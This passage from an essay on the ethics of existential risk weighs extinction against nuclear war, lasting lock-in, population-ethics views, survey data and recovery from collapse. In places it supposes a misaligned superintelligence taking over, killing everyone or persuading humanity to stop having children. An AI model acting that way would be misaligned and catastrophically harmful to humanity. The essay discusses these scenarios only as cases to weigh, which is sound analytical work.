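One argument, similar to a suggestion by Bostrom, is that any reasonably good civilisation will improve until it is close to the best possible one. People who become extremely rich might also run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as the desire to collect star systems. And people with sincere moral goals might be wrong about morality and spend everything on temples to their god.

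Another possibility is that value has an upper limit low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it. A future with a hundred billion free and very happy people might already be close to the best possible one. The idea of a limit is intuitive, and it helps with some puzzles about tiny probabilities of enormous value. But it is hard to believe that badness has a similar limit, since a world full of torture seems to get much worse as it grows. Futures could then lie anywhere between neutral and extremely bad, rather than falling into two groups.

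The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. A civilisation that did anything else would achieve close to nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests the best experiences could be far better than ordinary ones. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

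Even if the best uses of resources are far better than the others, different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. If a group that used resources in the best way controlled 30% of them, the future would have about 30% of the value it could have had. Uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a flatter one makes intermediate values more likely. MacAskill and Assadi admit that uncertainty would not weaken it much if the stakes were far higher in the two-peaked case, but they doubt that anyone can reliably compare the stakes between the two cases.

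Readers of the paper have objected that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one case where it gives bad advice does not show that another rule would do better in practice. They have also argued that rival powers may find it much easier to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on which values or institutions should last. These are good reasons to keep Maxipok as a guide for action, but a net-risk calculation can use the weights themselves without rounding them.

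Two other objections concern the weights. One is that most changes that permanently lead away from the best futures would destroy over 90% of the value and so already count as existential catastrophes, which would make a lasting loss of 5% unusual. The other is that if space were divided among a vast number of groups instead of a few, their differences would average out, and most futures in which humanity survived that long would have similar total value. Both are plausible, but neither seems strong enough to justify treating every intermediate weight as 0 or 1.

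Another defence of Maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because the effects of everything else eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping backup copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. The first groups to settle other star systems might also keep them forever, if the distances make attack difficult. MacAskill and Assadi think some such lock-in of values, institutions or power this century is at least as likely as extinction.

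They recommend working on any issue where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the worked example, halving the risk of nuclear war just meets that threshold.

### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, during Existential Choices Debate Week, users of the EA Forum debated whether it was better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or improve the futures in which "we" survive. The forum's *Discussion Thread* defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. An AI that killed every human and then built its own civilisation could therefore count as survival. One voter ignored the definition because it was far from what people normally mean by extinction. The organisers later explained that a world run by AI without consciousness or moral value should count as extinction.

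People's estimates of the risk depended heavily on the definition. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett (2025), one participant put the chance of total extinction this century well below 1%, because an AI catastrophe would probably leave the AI behind. MacAskill guessed a 1% to 5% chance of reaching a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI, put the risk at about 90% if development continues as it is. He expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere, and he doubts that the AI itself would matter morally. This disagreement is partly about how likely a takeover is and partly about whether anything valuable would remain afterwards.

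MacAskill's main argument for improving the future was that few people work on it. Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows that people alive today would pay a great deal to avoid being killed, so society may eventually spend a lot on preventing extinction. But hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant star systems are put to good use. This is a reason to direct extra money and talent towards better futures, but it does not show that a mediocre future is as bad as extinction.

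The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that extinction is certain to be permanent, while changes to values and institutions might fade unless lock-in happens soon. MacAskill considered lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, but Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. Neither argued for these probabilities in detail.

Some voters in the *Discussion Thread* doubted that anyone could predictably improve the distant future. One added that a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, whereas preventing extinction is good on most moral views. Several voters thought that a long future might contain more suffering than happiness. On their view, extinction could not be the benchmark for a near-total loss of value, because survival might be worse.

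### How lasting background risk changes the weights

Measuring catastrophes by the long-term value lost gives extinction enormous weight because the future could be very long. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that giving extinction this much weight conflicts with believing that existential risk is high. If humanity is likely to go extinct in a later century anyway, extinction in this century destroys less expected value.

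Suppose every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk per century stays constant, the expected future is worth 4 centuries at a risk of 20%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century on average, because the same danger returns in the next. Halving this century's risk gains half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

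The formula also implies a weight for recoverable catastrophes. Suppose a disaster wipes out the value of the next century, after which humanity is back where it would have been. The expected loss is *v*(1 − *r*), compared with *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for extinction, so the disaster has a weight of *r* relative to extinction. At a lasting risk of 20%, extinction is five times as bad as the lost century, and at 0.1% it is a thousand times as bad.

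On this basis, the war's 2% could represent the loss of about two centuries at an extinction risk of 1% per century. At a risk of 20% per century, losing even one century would raise the war's weight to 20%. The two paths in the worked example would then tie if a takeover destroyed 37.5% of long-term value, up from 15%. If a takeover still destroyed 90%, AI would remain the worse choice, with an expected loss of 5.1% against 3%.

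With growth, the result depends on how completely survivors recover. If each century is worth one unit more than the one before, a lost century has a weight of 4% at a risk of 20%, provided the survivors catch up. If they stay a century behind forever, the weight is 20% again. Growth also makes preventing extinction more valuable, though the increase is extremely large mainly for people who think the risk is already low. With constant value, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 of today's centuries at a risk of 20%, and almost 50,000 at 0.2%.

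In a 2023 paper, Thorstad applies the same idea to counts of future people. A risk of 20% per century reduces Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives to about 4 billion. Falling birth rates could also keep the number of future people small without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. In that case, a major war or famine might prevent roughly 1% to 10% as many future lives as extinction would. The projection is weak evidence about the very long term because birth rates could change a great deal over several centuries. But it shows that a war could have substantial weight even if survivors rebuild completely.

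### Whether the risk will soon fall

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technology has made existential risk high, but the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table assumes that the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, and that every century has the same value.

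| Length of dangerous period | Expected future | Weight of losing the next century | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 641 centuries | 0.12% | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 330 centuries | 0.24% | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 111 centuries | 0.7% | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 15 centuries | 5% | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 4 centuries | 20% | 0.1 centuries |

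If the danger passes within a few centuries, extinction is again hundreds of times as bad as a lost century. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the results are almost the same as if it never ended. For extinction to be that much worse, the later risk must also be very low. With a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 1.6 centuries instead of 16.

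*High risk, low reward* examines several reasons to expect a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example more patient and united. Thorstad finds this too vague. China and India each contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people each government cares about by less than seven. Even for the United States, with about 4%, the number would grow only about 25-fold. That would be a large improvement, but perhaps not enough to lower the risk from 20% to 0.1%.

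In an early version of Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, people value extra consumption less and survival more as they get richer, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the greatest dangers seem to come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could direct them towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country pays for its own efforts while most of the benefit goes to others, so countries will probably spend too little.

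Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only about 1 in 10,000. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection from a superintelligent AI that had already taken over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but people could not build them for a long time.

These doubts about a rapid fall in risk are reasonable, but they do not make a constant risk of 20% likely. Even a small chance that the risk will fall greatly raises the expected value of the future. Someone who gives a 10% probability to a two-century time of perils and 90% to permanent danger should expect a future worth about 68 centuries, not 4. The next century's share of that value then falls from 20% to about 1.2%. Thorstad's argument therefore greatly reduces the gap between extinction and a recoverable catastrophe only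 for someone who is very confident that the danger will last.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This may be the most important case for a net-risk calculation, because the length of the future would then depend on whether people build AI. Suppose the extinction risk would stay at 1% per century without advanced AI but fall to 0.1% after a successful launch. The expected future would be 99 centuries without AI and 999 after a successful launch, so launching would be better if it carried less than about a 90% risk of total loss. But if better institutions could lower the extinction risk to 0.2% without AI, the expected future without it would be 499 centuries, and the highest acceptable risk from launching would be about 50%.

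## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves

Thorstad objected to giving extinction so much weight because there may be fewer future lives than people assume. A more basic objection is that people who never exist lose nothing, in which case extinction may be hardly worse than the deaths it involves.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this question in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to see the second difference as bigger.

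Deaths alone cannot justify this. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the other war would kill only 80 million more. Parfit's conclusion needs something like these premises:

1. If humanity survives, a very large number of people will live in the future.
2. Their lives will be good overall.
3. It is a loss if these people never live.
4. The survivors of the 99% war would probably rebuild, so most of this future would still happen.

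Three of these claims are mainly predictions about numbers, quality of life and recovery. The argument depends most on the claim that the absence of future people is a loss, because without that claim the predictions make no difference.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage defend that claim with a historical example in their 2013 essay *Preventing human extinction*. If the ancient eruption of the Toba volcano in Indonesia had wiped out humanity, the about 100 billion people who have lived since then would never have existed. The deaths in the eruption seem trivial next to the loss of all those lives and everything they achieved. The example is persuasive, but the people judging it are among those who would never have lived, and nobody would have been left to miss them.

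### How much the future has to count

Let *F* be the loss if no future people ever live, divided by the loss from killing everyone alive today. Let *q* be the chance that the survivors of the 99% war never recover, in which case the whole future is lost. Then

loss from the 99% war = 0.99 + *qF*

loss from extinction = 1 + *F*

The difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war if

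*F*(1 − 2*q*) > 0.98

If the survivors are certain to recover, Parfit's conclusion holds as long as all future people together matter at least about as much as the people alive today. If there is a 10% chance that they don't recover, *F* has to be above about 1.2. If that chance is 50% or more, the conclusion is false however large the future is, because the 99% war destroys at least half of that future on average.

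The worked example is even more sensitive to future people. AI reduces the expected loss by 30 million lives, or 0.375% of the world's population, if only deaths count. If the long-term losses of 2% for war and 90% for takeover apply to future people, AI increases the expected loss by 3% of *F*, and the two paths tie when *F* is one eighth. So anyone who thinks the whole future matters more than a billion present lives should reject AI in that example.

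### What theories of population ethics imply

Totalism gives Parfit the clearest support, because it holds that every additional happy life makes the outcome better by the same amount, however many people already exist. If each future life counts as much as one death today, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives make *F* about 1.25 million. With 24 billion future lives, which is within the range of the low projection Thorstad cites, *F* is only 3.

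Totalism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and it is the usual objection to totalism. Totalism also implies that a future full of such lives could matter more than the lives of everyone alive today. Many people find this very hard to accept, though they could still think that a future full of excellent lives matters a great deal.

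On a strict person-affecting view, *F* is zero because nobody is worse off for never having existed. The 99% war is therefore 99% as bad as extinction, or 99.5% as bad if the survivors lose half of their remaining well-being. But the strict view also ignores most of the lasting damage from a war. People born two centuries later would not have existed without the war, so as long as their lives are worth living, it has not made them worse off.

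Many people have the intuition that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It can seem to imply that extinction would be good, because any long future will contain some miserable people, and the happy ones would not make up for them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that this does not follow.

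Suppose that only one person exists, with a well-being of 5. According to the asymmetry, adding a second person with a well-being of 1 makes things neither better nor worse. Two people at 4 would be better than one at 5 and one at 1, because the total is higher and they are equal. So two people at 4 cannot be worse than the first person alone at 5, even though the first person is worse off. Adding a happy life has cancelled that loss. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". Mogensen shows that it can also cancel the badness of adding a miserable life, so the asymmetry does not show that extinction would be better.

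Greedy neutrality can also cancel benefits. Suppose one person's wellbeing rises from 5 to 6 and a second person comes into existence at 1. Two people at 5 would be better than this, but no better than the first person alone at 5. So the change is not an improvement, even though the first person gains and nobody loses. By similar reasoning, sparing 80 million people might not make the 99% war better than extinction if billions of new people then followed. This is hard to believe, and it means the asymmetry gives no definite weight to extinction.

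Critical-level views are a compromise. On these views, adding a person makes the outcome better only if their lifetime well-being is above some positive level. If future people have an average well-being of 100 and the critical level is 50, adding them counts half as much as it does on totalism. If the critical level is 110, adding them makes the outcome worse. A critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion could therefore imply that a future of fairly good lives is worse than extinction.

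Each number in the table is the badness of extinction divided by the badness of the 99% war, assuming a 10% chance that the war's survivors never recover. The war's loss weight is 1 divided by that number.

| View | With 24 billion future lives | With 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 3.1 | 10 |
| Critical level at half of future people's well-being | 2.2 | 10 |
| Strict person-affecting view | 1.01 | 1.01 |
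| Asymmetry with greedy neutrality | No definite number | No definite number |
| Asymmetry with simple addition, if 1% of future lives are as bad as the others are good | 0.98 | Extinction would be an improvement |
| Critical level 10% above future people's well-being | 0.73 | Extinction would be an improvement |

Even on totalism, extinction is at most ten times as bad as the war, because the war carries a 10% chance of losing the same future. If the survivors were certain to recover, extinction would be over a million times as bad with 10¹⁶ future lives, but only about four times as bad with 24 billion. So to estimate how much worse extinction is, a totalist should probably spend more time on the chance of recovery than on the size of the future.

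### Reasons that do not depend on future happiness

One can reject totalism and still think that extinction would be much worse than the deaths it involves. Parfit mentioned the loss of future progress in science, art and morality. Coghlan explains in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* that Parfit thought ethics had the most progress still to make, because religious assumptions had held it back. Coghlan would include among the losses a much wider range of achievements, the diversity of human cultures and the capacity to care morally for others.

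Mogensen doubts that more achievement always makes history better. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. If the same is true of humanity, a long and comfortable decline could make its history worse as a whole. The idea seems more plausible for a director's career than for humanity. Even if later generations produced no great art, it would be strange to wish they had never lived because they lowered the average.

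Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, instead considers how much people alive now depend on later generations. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He imagines learning that the earth will be destroyed 30 days after his own death, or that everyone has become infertile. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, he thinks many activities would then lose much of their value to people, including medical research, political reform and having children, and possibly even art and the pleasures of food and sex. In published comments on his lectures, the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt doubted that the effect would be so broad, since people value many things for their own sake.

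If Scheffler is right, extinction can be very bad for existing people even when it kills nobody. Suppose that universal infertility reduced everyone's quality of life by a quarter for their remaining 40 years. The loss would be 80 billion QALYs, a quarter of the loss from killing everyone immediately. This effect matters most when people see extinction coming. It adds little to Parfit's comparison, because people who die suddenly in a war have no time to lose interest in their work.

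Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. On his view, the right response to something valuable is to want it to continue, much as people want a species or a great work of art to survive. This would explain why many people hope humanity will last for a very long time without wanting the population to be as large as possible.

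Frick gives a reason to avoid extinction but doesn't quantify how strong it is. Parfit's conclusion would follow only if humanity's survival mattered about as much as the lives of all 8 billion people alive today, even if the survivors of the 99% war were sure to recover. Someone could agree with Frick that humanity is valuable in itself and still think its survival matters much less than that.

There are also doubts about whether humanity deserves this attitude. Mogensen points out that people can also be cruel, and that Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable species must also consider how many of them humans are driving to extinction. It is also unclear what has to survive. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways, without clear agreement. An AI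 civilisation could not carry on humanity if the word means the species, but perhaps it could if the word means certain intellectual and moral capacities.

In a 2017 paper, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses contractualism to examine what would make extinction wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction, which are that it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count, because only existing people can object to a principle on their own behalf. On her view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a totalist, had called such a choice "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

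Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to both Frick and Finneron-Burns that possible people may have claims to exist. If so, contractualism could give some weight to the lives that extinction prevents. But it is odd to think that someone who never exists has a complaint, and even if possible people have claims, these could be much weaker than an existing person's claim not to be killed. In any case, deciding whether extinction would be wrong does not directly settle how much weight to give the loss. One could think that nobody would do anything wrong if everyone chose not to have children, and still be sad that humanity ended.

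### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process that may involve pain, fear and early death, from being extinct, the condition afterwards in which no humans exist. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad, while on further-loss views the condition is bad too. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than humanity's continued existence, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

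In a 2025 paper, Torres applies this to a superintelligence that causes human extinction. If it killed everyone within a week, people on all three sides could agree that the killing was terrible. If it instead used honest arguments to persuade everyone that having children is wrong, and the last human died peacefully about 120 years later, people with equivalence views would have no objection, but people with further-loss views would still see an enormous tragedy. Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view, but stresses that a violent extinction would be worse than its death toll alone would make it, because people could not comfort themselves that life would go on.

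The distinction helps with comparing causes of extinction. On an equivalence view, what an AI builds after killing everyone doesn't affect how bad the extinction is, so the AI's survival would be no reason to treat a fatal takeover as less bad than an equally painful pandemic.

### Whether extinction would be good for other animals

Some people think animals would be better off without humanity. The philosopher Todd May, whose argument Mogensen discusses, thinks humans cause animals so much torment that human extinction might be desirable. In *Would extinction be so bad?* (Crisp, 2021), Roger Crisp considers the value of the planet's continued existence an open question, given how much suffering it contains. An essay published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre similarly concludes that it is not obvious that one should deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

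Farming is the easiest part of this argument to quantify. In 2007, American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat, or about 30 for each American. These birds live for only six or seven weeks, so about four are alive at any time for each American. If a year of such a chicken's life is a quarter as bad as a year of human life is good, the harm to the chickens cancels out the good of the human lives, even before counting other farmed animals. People disagree widely about how bad these chickens' lives are. Mogensen cites one author who calls their lives the most wretched of any farm animal's, and two others who think the birds do not suffer on a large scale, since they have plenty of food and only about 5% die before slaughter.

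One reply is that some human goods, such as understanding and autonomy, might matter more than any amount of mild suffering. Mogensen shows that a version of totalism can allow this by ranking higher goods first and using lower ones only to break ties. He suggests that the best human lives might then outweigh any number of chicken lives, if the chickens' lives are only slightly worse than nothing. This reply does not help if the chickens suffer severely.

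A more practical reply is that farming could change. Parfit thought our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering, and they might do the same for animals. But this hope is weak evidence about what people will do with more wealth and technology.

It is unclear whether humans are bad for wild animals. Populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about forty years, which is a loss if these animals have good lives. But many species produce huge numbers of young that die almost immediately, and if most wild animals have bad lives, fewer of them may be better. On a critical-level view, fewer could be better even if their lives are slightly good. Humans might also be the only species that could protect life on Earth from the brightening sun about a billion years from now.

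The effect on animals also depends on the cause of extinction. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would probably leave distantly related animals alive. A nuclear war might kill many of them, and a misaligned AI that used the whole planet for its own purposes could kill them all. So even someone who accepts the argument about animals has little reason to welcome every kind of extinction. But for people who think that animal suffering is severe and likely to continue, the argument does make human extinction less bad, or even good.

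### How most people compare the outcomes

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

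Other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. In the last, they read that humanity would have a future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

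| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good long-term future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people think the first difference is greater. In the original version, the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, and most participants answered as if deaths were what mattered. But many gave a different answer when the researchers replaced the deaths with sterilisation or mentioned the future. Among Americans, though, the answers about sterilisation were not clearly different from those in the original version.

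Schubert and colleagues suggest that people who reflected more carefully might agree with Parfit. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. However, the reminder also told participants that survivors could recover, and the version with the very good future said that they would. Because participants were given two of Parfit's premises, their answers do not show that most people would share his conclusion after making up their own minds about recovery and the quality of future lives.

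Survey respondents also disagreed somewhat about whether future people matter. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad, but the same people were close to neutral (4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7) on whether a new happy person makes the world better. Those who thought a new happy person does were a little more likely to consider extinction bad, but expecting a good future was more strongly related to how bad they considered extinction.

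Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked again whether extinction would be bad, but did not repeat the comparison of the two differences. Between 66% and 70% said yes in two American samples (185 and 251 people) and one Chinese sample (143 people). Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Most participants pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, but on average they still considered extinction without any suffering bad.

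## Whether survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild, and what they would lose

Many of Schubert and colleagues' participants saw extinction as uniquely bad once they read that humanity could recover from any lesser catastrophe. Whether survivors would recover is a factual question, and for anyone who cares about the long term, the answer largely determines how much weight a nuclear war deserves. The worked example assumes that a war destroys 2% of long-term value.

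### What the 2% could consist of

A war could destroy long-term value because everyone eventually dies as a result, or because people live on but never rebuild an advanced civilisation. If they do rebuild, they may still do so late, with worse values or institutions, or in a more dangerous world. Let *e* be the chance that everyone dies out, *n* the chance that people survive without ever rebuilding, and *l* the average share of value lost if they do rebuild. If a permanent collapse counts as a total loss, the weight of the war is

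*w* = (*e* + *n*) + (1 − *e* − *n*)*l*

A 1% chance of no recovery (*e* and *n* together) and a 1% loss after recovery give an expected loss of 1% + 99% × 1%, or 1.99%. The 1% chance of no recovery could come from a 20% chance that a war brings down civilisation everywhere and a 5% chance that a fallen civilisation never returns.

Ord's estimates imply a similar figure. He gives a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century and a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so a full-scale war would have about a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe. That 2% excludes any loss after recovery. These are one person's informed guesses, but they suggest the example's figure is not absurdly low.

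The table's last column gives the share of long-term value a takeover would have to destroy for the two paths in the worked example to tie.

| Chance of no recovery | Loss after recovery | Weight of the war | Break-even weight of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 93% |

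If a takeover destroys 90% of long-term value, both inputs have to reach about 38% for the AI path to be as good as the other. Being very optimistic about recovery barely changes this break-even point, because AI still removes 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk.

Counting permanent collapse as a total loss is reasonable if the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives. It makes less sense under the low population projections that Thorstad cites. A steady population of 100 million farmers, each living 50 years, would add up to 2 trillion lives over a million years, far more than the 24 billion lives in an advanced civilisation whose population soon dwindles.

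### How many people would die

Hunger might cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight and cool the planet for years. Climate, crop and fishery models give the following results for a set of countries with a combined population of 6.7 billion in 2010.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Deaths from the explosions | People without food by the end of the second year |
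|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

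In the largest war, temperatures over farmland fall by up to 15°C, and three to four years after the war crops yield about 90% fewer calories than before. The 3 billion deaths in the worked example are slightly more than the toll of the 500-weapon war.

The last column depends heavily on how people behave. It assumes that countries stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year and divert half of their animal feed to people. Each country then feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. If the whole world instead shared its food equally, wasted none and ate all the feed, there could be enough food for everyone even after the 500-weapon war. The models leave out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, but also shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

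Researchers also disagree about the soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review the US Congress ordered, finds uncertainty at every step from the choice of targets to the famine, and notes that these uncertainties accumulate. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s. A blast can put out flames, or leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires later. The review did no modelling of its own, but its proposed scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the last row of the table. It also considers a country more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

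Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that researchers mostly agree on what would happen if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons generally do not. An estimate based on the university work puts almost 70 times as much soot into the stratosphere per kiloton as one based on work at Los Alamos. If the same ratio held for the largest war in the table, the lower estimate would be about 2 million tonnes of soot, less than the table's figure for the smallest war.

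Ross attributes much of the disagreement to institutional interests. If a successful first strike would still starve the country that launched it, threatening one makes little sense, and the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that relies on such threats. Their interest in that strategy is a good reason to check their assumptions carefully, but it is not evidence about soot, and Ross accepts that some of their criticisms are fair. Smoke from recent forest fires in Canada and Australia rose high into the stratosphere, as the university scientists' models predict. But those fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

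For anyone who judges outcomes by the number of deaths, whether building AI looks worthwhile can depend on this dispute. In the worked example, AI reduces expected deaths only if a nuclear war would kill more than 2.4 billion people. If there were little cooling and the war killed 300 million, expected deaths would be 110 million without AI and 215 million with it.

### Whether a collapse could end in extinction

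Whether anyone would be left to rebuild matters more for long-term value. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked how likely it is that everyone would die within about a generation of a catastrophe that caused civilisation to collapse. Collapse here means that industrial farming, water, power, transport and government all fail worldwide for more than six months.

| Catastrophe | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
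|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity dies, with no damage to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% die, with major damage and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% die, with extensive damage and a more severe winter | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The war in the worked example leaves 5 billion people alive. Most of the experts she spoke to doubted that civilisation would collapse everywhere even if half of humanity died, as long as infrastructure and climate were intact.

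She expects the remaining food and supplies to last survivors between one and ten years, during which they could learn to farm or fish. Many would not need to learn, since between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Inexperience can be fatal. The more than 100 men of the 19th-century Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But humanity would end only if survivors failed in a similar way everywhere on Earth, and a few hundred people in one place might be enough to repopulate the planet.

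Rodriguez illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance that all die out is 45%, but a 99% chance of dying out is much harder to believe for a group that large.

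The assumption that groups survive or die independently is the weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 1% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a persistent engineered pathogen, the risk of extinction is at least 1% however many groups there are. A nuclear winter would also affect everyone at once, although unevenly. In the models, Australia's main crops and fisheries produce about a quarter more food than usual in the second year after the largest war. Even the safest places could become dangerous if survivors crowded into them and fought over them with any remaining nuclear weapons.

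Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would create a risk of human extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. This fits Rodriguez's conclusion, but neither is strong evidence. Rodriguez spent only a few hours on some parts of the question and calls her work a first step, though she may have spent more time on it than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Still, extinction soon after a nuclear war seems unlikely to account for much of the 2%.

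### Whether civilisation would return

Survivors might also live on indefinitely without rebuilding. However, a video by A Happier World, which summarises a chapter of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, gives several examples of recovery. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but did little to hold back Europe's technology and economy, and the population recovered within two centuries. Hiroshima had working water pumps and a limited rail service within days of the atomic bomb, and regained its population within a decade. Rome, which declined in the fifth century, did not pass its former peak until the 1930s.

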